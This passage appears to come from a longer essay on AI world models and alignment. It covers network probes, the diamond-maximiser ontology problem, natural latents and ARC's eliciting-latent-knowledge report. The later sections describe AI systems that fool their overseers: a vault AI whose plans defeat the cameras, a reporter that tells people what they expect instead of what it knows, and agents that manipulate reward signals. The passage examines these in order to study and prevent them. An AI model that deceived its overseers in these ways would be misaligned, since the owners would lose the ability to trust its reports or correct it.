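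Liu and colleagues began with how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own symbol. Before training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of intervals at opposite ends of the solar system. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the true coordinates from the trained network's representations of the symbols, they got an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. It would be difficult to compute a force that depends on $1/r^2$ from such imprecise positions.

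Their remedy was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and to add noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get Newton's version, they also had to limit how far back it could look. The reason lies in the form of Newton's law. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at time step $t$, $M$ is the mass of the sun and $\Delta t$ is short, then approximately

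$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} = 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

A planet's next position depends only on its last two, provided the sun's mass is known. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve. This is hard with only the most recent positions, and Liu and colleagues report that a network limited to those came to represent forces instead.

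This makes the original result less surprising but does not overturn it. Accurate predictions did not show which model the network had learned, and the researchers obtained Newton's model only by choosing a design that favoured it. They could choose that design because they already knew the law they were looking for.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also retrained Othello networks to draw the board. The drawings often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on the mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. The networks seemed to group together different boards that permit the same next moves. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that probes could read Othello-GPT's board almost perfectly. However, probes and edits examine what a network uses for the task it has already learned, whereas retraining shows which distinctions it relies on when learning a new one. A network can therefore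 represent every disc and still generalise mainly by which moves are legal.

### Questions about a whole environment

A person who knows a kitchen can predict when a covered pot will boil, notice that someone has moved the knives, and plan a meal. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) proposes testing AI systems in a similar way, with several kinds of question about one environment. Some questions, such as whether one state can be reached from another, depend on how the whole environment works, so a record of a single visit may not contain the answer.

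In the test, the system first explores a small grid world with no reward and no time limit, and can reset it at any time. It then faces one of three tasks: choosing the correct content for a hidden part of the grid, detecting when one of the rules changes, or bringing part of the grid into a given arrangement. There were 43 worlds, each with all three tasks. Some resembled video games, while others simulated things like growing plants.

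The researchers compared 517 people with five language models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a Qwen3 model. People scored higher than the models in every world and on every type of task. Spending more on computation did not reliably help, since more expensive models did better in 25 of the worlds but not in the other 18.

People also reset the world and waited more often than the models did. Each made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, while the two together made up less than 7% of every model's. Claude never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone would to check a hypothesis. The models sometimes noted that new observations contradicted the rules they had inferred, but still used the old rules to answer.

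The comparison favours the people in one respect. Many participants made little effort, so the researchers used the 80th-percentile score from 20 human attempts at each problem, but they gave each model only one attempt. The gap therefore does not show how a typical participant compares with a typical model run. The results also cover only models from 2025, and later models may do much better.

The test also requires a model to learn a new world quickly, which the taxi and orbit networks never had to do. A low score could mean that the model explored badly, drew the wrong conclusions or planned badly despite having a correct world model. Warrier and colleagues suggest that the main problems were exploring and updating beliefs, but note that they have not tested whether more resets would make a model learn more.

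### A proof that general agents contain a world model

However, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proves mathematically that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the rules never change, and that the agent can see the full state. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions accordingly. A simple goal is to bring about some state, either immediately or eventually. A complex goal is a sequence of simple ones, or a choice between sequences, and its *depth* $n$ is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success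 must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to make the agent choose between two goals when it can achieve only one. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it, and the researcher wants to find this number. The robot can aim for the door to open more than $k$ times in its next 100 pushes, or at most $k$ times. Its first action shows which goal it chose. A competent robot picks the first goal if $k$ is 20 and the second if $k$ is 95. It should switch near $k = 70$, so the researcher can read the probability from the point where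 it switches.

An imperfect robot may change its choice somewhat too early or too late. Longer sequences reduce this uncertainty, just as more coin tosses give a better estimate of a coin's bias. If $P$ is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%, the maximum error is about 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.024 for goals of depth 1,001. For goals of depth 1, the bound does not limit the error. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action provably does not need a world model.

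The method also worked when the assumptions did not hold. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state and shows that a narrower set of goals is enough.

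The taxi networks do not contradict the theorem, because they are not as general as it requires. Their only goal is to reach a destination, which has depth 1 even if the route has 100 turns. A network that met the assumptions would also have to follow instructions such as "go to the museum, then the station, then the park, or else visit these other places in this order", for any junctions and in any order. It would pass through the same junctions by many routes, so it could not rely on a separate set of heuristics for each kind of journey.

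The theorem's error bound is especially tight for a street map. The result of each turn is certain, so $P$ is always 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. An agent that met the assumptions for goals of depth 2 would therefore encode every street correctly. The taxi networks' maps contain errors, so the networks must fail at some goals of this kind. They had already failed when detours made the task only slightly different from the one they had learned.

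The theorem also supports only limited conclusions about the agent itself. The calculation gives the environment's true behaviour, to within the error, but Richens and colleagues stress that they have not shown that the agent uses this information to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. Recovering the agent's own model of the environment, mistakes included, requires assuming instead that its choices are nearly optimal according to that model.

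In both calculations, the researcher also supplies the list of states, because the goals given to the agent refer to those states. A researcher who gave Othello-GPT's successors goals about black and white discs would get answers about black and white, even from an agent that represented discs only as "mine" and "yours". The method can therefore recover how a world behaves without revealing how the agent represents it.

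## The diamond maximiser: goals written in terms the AI later gives up

Richens and colleagues' method uses goals about a fixed list of states that the researcher supplies. A designer who writes a lasting goal for an AI also has to choose a list of things and states. But an AI that keeps learning may replace its model with a better one that divides the world differently, and the goal may then refer to things the new model does not contain.

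De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how the atoms there move. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new model may not include atoms at all, so it is no longer obvious which states satisfy the goal.

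### A goal defined over carbon atoms

The best-known version of the problem is a thought experiment about an AI that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses diamond because it seems easy to define, unlike happiness or justice. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. The AI has unlimited computing power, so it cannot fail merely because the calculation is too hard.

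Suppose the programmers know the chemistry of about 1900 but no nuclear physics. In the AI's model, every atom is an indivisible object with a type number and a list of the atoms it has bonds with. Carbon is type 6. For a possible world $w$, the programmers can then write the goal as

$$U(w) = \text{the number of type-6 atoms in } w \text{ with bonds to exactly four type-6 atoms}$$

The AI considers every possible universe of such atoms, compares each with its observations, and chooses the action it expects to produce the most diamond. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic, after AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes.

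The real universe contains nuclei and electrons, and the AI eventually sees experimental results that reveal them. A sensible agent would presumably decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, that a covalent bond is a pair of shared electrons, and that it should carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and states that no known formula would produce it.

AIXI-atomic cannot take this step, because it can only consider universes of indivisible atoms. The simplest such universe that fits the new evidence contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's camera. The AI would therefore conclude that it was looking at a simulation, and would try to maximise the diamond in the world that contains the computer. Its actions are hard to predict, but there is little reason to expect it to make real diamonds.

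The programmers could avoid this particular failure by defining carbon in terms of protons. But protons consist of quarks, and physicists may one day find that quarks consist of something else. People have known about quantum fields for less than a century, so it would be risky to assume that today's list of basic things is final.

A new definition also requires choices that the old one did not. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 nuclei have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds, so a chemist who knew nothing of neutrons would have counted it as carbon without making a decision. Once the AI's model includes neutrons, someone has to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, since someone can know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about it.

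The problem can also arise without new physics. A realistic AI would not model every atom. It would think about wings when designing an aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry, and it would keep looking for more efficient ways to represent both. According to Arbital, such an AI would probably find a better way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they are made of. Its goal would then need re-linking to the new representation too.

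### Ways to find the diamonds again

Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the AI senses, because its camera produces the same kind of data whatever its theory of physics. But an AI that wanted to see diamonds could put pictures of diamonds in front of its camera. De Blanc rejects goals based on a reward signal for a similar reason. The people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

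The designer could instead look for diamonds inside the AI's model. This won't work with the original AIXI, whose hypotheses can be any computer program. A program might predict the camera's data perfectly without storing anything a person could recognise as a count of diamonds. Arbital therefore considers restricting the AI to hypotheses in a more readable language, such as one made of objects, categories and causes. If diamond is a useful category, the best hypothesis should include it. But the best hypothesis might describe a computer running some other program, and the categories would then be hidden inside that program.

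Even with a readable model, the designer has to work out which category in it represents diamond. They could search for something made of six small things of one kind, six of another and six of a third, with bonds to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The AI could repeat the search whenever its model changed, but this works only if the designer can guess roughly how a future model will represent carbon. The description also excludes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, and the designer may not have intended that.

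Another approach is to show the AI labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever causes them. A picture has many causes, including the stone, the lamp and the photographer, so this method can also return several candidates. Arbital describes a further difficulty, which it credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An AI might come to believe that powerful minds elsewhere were simulating many copies of it. Those minds would then be the most probable cause of its pictures, and they could choose what its goal referred to.

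When several candidates remain, the AI could ask its programmers. Arbital describes this as preferable to letting the AI pursue a weighted mixture of all the candidates. But the AI also needs a definition of "programmer". If that definition refers to people made of carbon atoms, the same discovery could leave the AI unable to find anyone to ask.

These difficulties don't prove that re-linking is impossible. Arbital suggests that it might be manageable in practice for an AI whose model changes slowly enough for programmers to inspect each update. The problem may also need more than one solution. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that "ontology identification" covers many problems of varying difficulty. Some come from a change in the level of detail, others from a change in the physical or social context.

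### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc proposes a procedure for translating a goal from an old model, $O_0$, to a new one, $O_1$. He calls the whole model, including its rules, an "ontology". Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Another table, $A$, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The actions and the possible readings are the same in both models, because the agent still has the same body.

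The translation is a table $\phi$. For each new state $j$, it gives the probability $\phi_{ij}$ that $j$ corresponds to the old state $i$. If the old goal gave state $i$ a utility of $U_0(i)$, the new goal gives state $j$ the average

$$U_1(j) = \sum_i U_0(i)\,\phi_{ij}$$

To choose $\phi$, de Blanc also introduces a table $\phi^{-1}$ for translating in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of tables, translating the new model's current state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating the answer back ($\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$) should give nearly the same result as predicting directly in the new model ($T_1^x$). The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

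De Blanc measures closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$, this is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and large when $q$ gives a low probability to something that often happens. He adds up the divergences for all the states in each table and looks for the $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ that minimise the total:

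$$\sum_x \Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big] + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The last two terms follow his description in words. His printed formula has an extra table in each, which makes the table sizes incompatible.

His example is an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the one at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the best result was the following $\phi$:

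| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal assigned a utility of 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to the others. The translated goal therefore assigns 1 to new cell 5 and 0 to the others, so the agent goes to the right-hand end of the longer corridor. De Blanc regards this as the intuitive answer.

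### Where the translation goes wrong

The result is less convincing for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 3, the translated goal would give new cell 4 a utility of 1 and the middle cell 0.496. The agent would value the middle cell about as much as an even chance of standing in new cell 4. Nothing in the original goal supports this exchange rate. The method treats an unclear translation as if it were uncertainty about a fact, and so produces the kind of weighted mixture that Arbital advises against. The small difference between 0.503 and 0.496 probably has no meaning either, because the corridor is symmetrical and the search found several solutions that it could not improve by small changes.

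De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle. By his figures, an agent that starts in the middle of the five-cell corridor has only a 0.276 probability of returning there, and is more likely to end up in either of the cells next to it.

Even for the right-hand end, the procedure may choose a place the designer didn't want. In the four-cell corridor, the right-hand end was also three steps from the left-hand end. Suppose the designer wanted the agent to stand under a lamp three steps from the left-hand end, and called that place the right-hand end because the two were the same. In the longer corridor, the lamp is above new cell 4, but the translated goal sends the agent to new cell 5. The old model could not reveal this mistake, just as the CoinRun levels contained nothing that separated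 the coin from the wall.

The procedure can also swap two states that the agent values very differently. Suppose a sealed box contains either a diamond or a piece of glass, and no action or sensor reading ever depends on which. Each model has one state for the diamond and one for the glass. De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states, so matching diamond with diamond scores exactly the same as matching diamond with glass. Half the time, an agent that wanted a diamond in the box could end up wanting glass.

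De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. He also leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, or if its models are continuous or use time steps of different lengths.

Commenters in the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* were more critical. One called the search for such algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing an ontology raises so many unsolved philosophical questions. Another asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on which of the two distributions counts as the true one.

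### Whether an AI would have such a crisis

AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense. Its *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it sees any evidence, includes only universes made of atoms, and its goal refers to those same atoms. New evidence can change which of these universes the agent believes in, but cannot lead it to believe in any other kind. If no arrangement of atoms explained the evidence well, the agent would become confused, but its goal would still have a definite meaning.

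This objection is correct but not reassuring, because the agent's goal keeps its meaning but stops referring to anything the designer cares about. De Blanc's agent, by contrast, does move to a new model. In practice, he would have the designer write the goal for one model and translate it into many others before switching the agent on. The agent would then avoid a crisis while running, but it would depend entirely on the translations.

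The problem also may not apply to AI systems that learn their goals, because no one writes down a utility for every state of a neural network's model. A commenter on Arbital's article argues that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example, which leads people to specify a world and point at the diamonds in it. If an AI can learn from its observations what a programmer is, it could use the same learning process to work out what a programmer is under a new theory of physics. The commenter reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently raised the same objection.

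Human experience provides some support for this. Chemists did not stop recognising diamonds when physicists discovered the nucleus. However, Arbital suggests that people sometimes have a mild form of the crisis when they learn that everything consists of atoms and wonder whether that leaves any room for love or free will.

The AI researcher Alex Turner proposed training an AI on a series of tasks that each ended with a reward near a diamond, so that it came to care about diamonds without anyone having to define them. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, fellow researcher Nate Soares expects the AI to care about a collection of other things instead, such as glittering objects, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. As the AI became more capable, it would have to resolve the conflicts between these goals, and there is no guarantee that it would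 end up pursuing diamonds.

Turner replies that the AI could acquire such goals in addition to a goal about diamonds. If it chose actions mainly by how many diamonds they would produce, it would also reject any change to itself that led to fewer diamonds. He accepts that the diamond goal might not form properly, but thinks fairly simple training methods could plausibly prevent this. He does not claim his AI would make as many diamonds as possible, and he considers maximisation the wrong problem to work on.

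Turner's argument explains why an AI might protect its goal, but not how it would recognise diamonds after its model had changed. To reject a plan that leads to fewer diamonds, the AI has to count the diamonds in the plan, using whatever concept of diamond it has by then. If that concept had gradually come to include cubic zirconia, the AI would not count it as a loss to make that instead. Some goals might no longer have a clear meaning at all. A robot that learned to stay near diamonds might later represent itself as a program running on several distant servers, and it would then be unclear what "near" meant.

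The commenter's objection therefore removes one version of the problem, because a learned goal does not need a hand-written definition. But the goal still depends on some feature of the AI's model. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, for example, had learned to find a yellow line, and nobody knew which feature of the line it was following until the researchers tested it on other objects.

### The pointers problem

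The same difficulty affects an AI that tries to learn what people want. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, describes it in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly care about trees, cars and other people, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They infer the objects and people from what they see. In a statistical model, a quantity inferred this way is called a *latent variable*.

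Let $Z$ stand for the latent variables in a person's world model, $X$ for what the person observes, and $u(Z)$ for how much they value each possibility. The person chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected value:

$$\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\left[u(Z) \mid X, a\right]$$

An AI that helps this person should increase $u(Z)$ itself, not the person's estimate of it. Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what people want by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. People give a low rank to pictures that show mass graves, but they don't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI concludes that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

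But $Z$ exists only in the person's model. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, the AI has nothing in the world to improve. Wentworth asks which things in the world, or in the AI's model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. If the AI adopts the person's model, it will predict poorly, but a better model may not contain the things the person cares about.

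Letting people choose from the AI's descriptions of its possible actions would not be enough, because people cannot predict all the consequences and some actions may not fit their world model at all. Wentworth's example is someone from before modern science judging a plan that involves genetic engineering. Watching people's behaviour would not be enough either, because someone can care about the happiness of a stranger whom their choices will never affect.

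Wentworth thinks the problem can sometimes be solved. Trees are a repeating pattern, so someone who examines one tree learns something about others. An alien with a very different mind could discover this pattern because it helps with prediction.

### Concepts that different minds should share

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that the structure of the world leads very different learners to many of the same high-level concepts. If it is true, an AI with a much better model than ours would still have concepts like "tree" and "diamond", and the designer's task would be to find them.

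Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to evidence for this from people and machines. Babies learn new words from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every possible meaning, so they must already have divided the world into likely candidates. Researchers also find interpretable features inside neural networks, and can often merge parts of different networks. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* cautiously concludes that networks' ontologies are "not totally alien".

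Wentworth and Lorell also prove when a translation between two models must exist. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. Bob's variable $\Lambda_B$ is a *mediator* if it accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that they are independent once its value is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda_B) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda_B)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda_B)$$

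Alice's variable $\Lambda_A$ is *redundant* if either part is enough to work it out, so that $\Lambda_A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. The theorem is that Bob's variable then determines Alice's. Given $\Lambda_B$, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent, but they are also always equal. Two independent quantities are always equal only if neither varies, so $\Lambda_A$ has just one possible value for each value of $\Lambda_B$.

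A variable that is both redundant and a mediator is a *natural latent*. If Alice and Bob each use one, each can translate the other's exactly into their own. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. You can work it out from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, studying one chunk gives you almost no further information about a distant one.

The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether each batch was mostly heads. The two batches nearly always agree, unless the coin is almost fair. Someone who has seen every flip in one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the other was mostly heads, where 1 bit would be complete uncertainty. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has,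 on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether a batch was mostly heads.

The theorem suggests how "diamond" could survive a change in physics. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two well-separated pieces of one gem. Either piece alone shows that the gem is diamond, so any model that fully explains what the pieces have in common must determine the material, whether the model contains atoms, nuclei or something nobody has thought of. But one piece does not show whether a particular atom in the other is carbon-14, so the theorem does not guarantee that different models will share the distinction between carbon-14 and other carbon. It also does not settle whether the designer should care about that distinction.

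Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that Alice and Bob divide up what they observe in the same way and make the same predictions about it. Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if the two parts are independent once you know some quantity, and that quantity can be worked out exactly from either part alone, which is rare outside simple examples. Even when a translation exists, someone still has to find out which latent each word or part of a network refers to.

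The theorem also does not prove that a learner will use a natural latent when one is available, though Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains what the parts have in common, so it suits a system with limited capacity. It can also be recovered from any one part, which helps when inputs are sometimes missing or wrong.

### Whether trained networks converge

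Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2024, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis is that images and text are partial views of the same reality, and that networks represent this reality in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger and more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. If the human brain also represents this reality, better networks should resemble the brain more closely too.

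Much of the evidence comes from comparing which items each network treats as similar. Researchers give two networks the same $n$ items, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other. For each item $i$, they find the $k$ items that network $A$ represents most similarly, $N_A(i)$, and do the same for network $B$. The *neighbour overlap* is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common:

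$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Other measures compare the overall pattern of similarities among all the items at once.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) weakened the hypothesis without refuting it. The paper found that many of these measures give higher scores to deeper or wider networks even when the networks do not agree more. It corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly paired items, and most of the apparent convergence in the overall pattern disappeared. Networks trained on different kinds of data still agreed substantially about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were.

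*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that such comparisons change two things at once. The local measures capture which items are related, while the global ones also depend on the exact geometry of the representations. After separating the two, the paper concludes that networks converge more on structure than on geometry. It reports the same pattern for networks that represent video and text.

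*Back into Plato's Cave* found that neighbour overlap also falls sharply as the test set grows, and inferred that networks share only a coarse structure. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute at least part of this drop to the way the measure works. In a set of 1,000 photographs, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog photograph are the closest 1% and might include many kinds of dog. In a set of 100,000, they are the closest 0.01% and might all show the same breed in the same pose. Networks therefore have to agree about much finer differences to get the same overlap on the larger set.

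Shi and colleagues also argue that the Platonic hypothesis requires a much stronger kind of agreement than neighbour overlap can demonstrate. Two networks could have the same neighbours for every item and still differ in larger distances or in where one category ends and another begins.

The reason the networks agree is also uncertain. They learn mostly from photographs and text that people produced about human-scale objects, so they may have picked up human categories from the data. An AI that learned mainly from scientific instruments might form different categories. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that it would still find many of the same concepts, but agreement among networks trained on human material is not a strong test of that prediction.

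If the diamond maximiser and its designer agreed about which things are neighbours, the designer could show it some diamonds and expect it to group other ordinary diamonds with them. This agreement would help less with unusual materials near the edge of the category. An AI that tries to make as much diamond as possible has a reason to look for the easiest material to make that its model still counts as diamond, and that material may be nothing like the examples.

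## The guarded vault: asking an AI what it knows

Unlike the diamond maximiser, which needs a definition of diamond that works anywhere in the universe, a security guard only has to keep one diamond where it is. The diamond's owner only needs an honest answer to whether it is still there. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that even this answer could be hard to get from an AI. Their report, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies AI safety theory, centres on an imaginary building called the SmartVault.

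### How the vault works

The SmartVault has too many sensors and anti-theft machines for a person to operate well, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a *predictor*, a neural network that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, and another network learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

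Some actions lead to a good video without protecting the diamond. For example, the vault might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. People can't see the difference in the video, and the actions are too complicated for them to follow. But the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, which it could hardly do without somehow representing the trick. Christiano and colleagues call such information *latent knowledge*, because the model has it but its output doesn't reveal it.

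The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues recommend this but don't want to depend on it, because a capable enough AI might find plans that fool every sensor, and the owner would have to keep adding more to keep up. They would rather ask the AI, so they add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The owner trains the reporter on scenes that people can judge with confidence and hopes that it will also answer honestly about scenes that they can't.

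### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that people and the predictor both reason with *Bayesian networks*, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities, so evidence about one variable changes the estimates of others. A person's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's might have a separate variable for what occupies each point in space.

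Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's conclusions into the person's terms. It finds the points that the diamond occupies and checks whether they are on the pedestal. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe. If a thief has left a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

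Suppose the owner trains the reporter on 10,000 labelled scenes, and the predictor is right about all of them. If people label every scene correctly, both reporters score 100%, so training on the score doesn't favour either. This is the same selection problem as the coin and the wall in CoinRun. Now suppose the camera misleads people in 100 of the scenes, so they write "yes" when the diamond has gone. The human simulator also answers "yes" and still scores 100%, while the direct translator correctly answers "no" in those scenes and scores 99%.

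| Errors in the labels | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1%, because the camera misled people | 100% | 99% |
| 1%, from random slips | 99% | 99% |

Mistakes favour the simulator only when they follow a pattern, because neither reporter can predict random ones.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves general versions of these results. It considers agents that earn the highest possible reward in every variant of their environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the reward is the evaluator's approval, but it means that a more capable agent is no safer. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, training can still produce the simulator, by the paper's general result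 about wrong goals. In the paper's example, an AI learns to check code using an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are right, the AI might learn to predict the engineer's opinion, which will be wrong about bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

Christiano and colleagues think that careful work could deal with most labelling errors. The owner could penalise an answer only when people are sure that another answer is better, and could train a second AI to point out ways a label might be wrong. If 10,000 scenes are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be tolerable. At one error per 100,000 scenes, there is about a 90% chance that all 10,000 labels are correct. Even with perfect labels, both reporters would fit the training data equally well, so Christiano and colleagues spend most of their report looking for a way to make training favour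 the honest one.

### Two remedies and their counterexamples

ARC's method is a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which that training would fail. The situation can be unlikely as long as it is coherent.

In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scenes. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. The operator knows the camera was fooled and writes "no", so a reporter that simulates the observer loses a point and the direct translator gains one.

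The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a better observer, one who checks for all one hundred weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels whenever the direct translator did. But the AI might later exploit something that no person understands, such as an unknown property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. The simulated observer would miss this however carefully they looked, because the human model lacks the necessary concept. AI assistants could teach people more science, but Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than training one to explain it.

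The builder can instead try to favour the direct translator when the scores are equal, by penalising complicated reporters. Training would then minimise

$$E(r) + \lambda\,C(r)$$

where $E(r)$ is the share of training questions that reporter $r$ gets wrong, $C(r)$ is its complexity and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between two models. If the dictionary is shorter, the translator wins the tie. It can even survive some bad labels. With the 1% error rate above, it wins if $\lambda\,(C_\text{simulator} - C_\text{translator})$ is greater than 0.01.

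This fails if the predictor is very large, because the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor while the human model stays the same size. If the predictor represents only fields, the dictionary has to translate fields into atoms, atoms into molecules, and molecules into solid objects before it can identify a diamond. The dictionary could eventually become more complicated than the human model, and the penalty would then favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues accept that this example is unrealistic, but point out that today's networks are already complex enough to make translation complicated. They have more hope for a penalty on computing time, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. However, they also describe cases where the simulator would still be faster.

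The theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* don't rule out penalties like these. They apply to training that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable agents, and a penalty is meant to favor some over others. A counterexample from the breaker shows only that a remedy isn't guaranteed to work, and the remedy may still work most of the time. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different penalties and data, and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. A faulty reporter will probably resemble a human simulator, which would give the reassuring answer, so an alarm that no person watching would have raised deserves attention.

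### Why a mismatch is harder to deal with than a lie

The informed cleaning robot was a liar in the sense that its own model contained the fact it concealed, so someone who could read the model would find the dirt there. The human simulator conceals nothing, because it answers from the video and never uses the part of the predictor that would contradict the video. If the predictor has no variable for the diamond, it may also contain no single fact to find.

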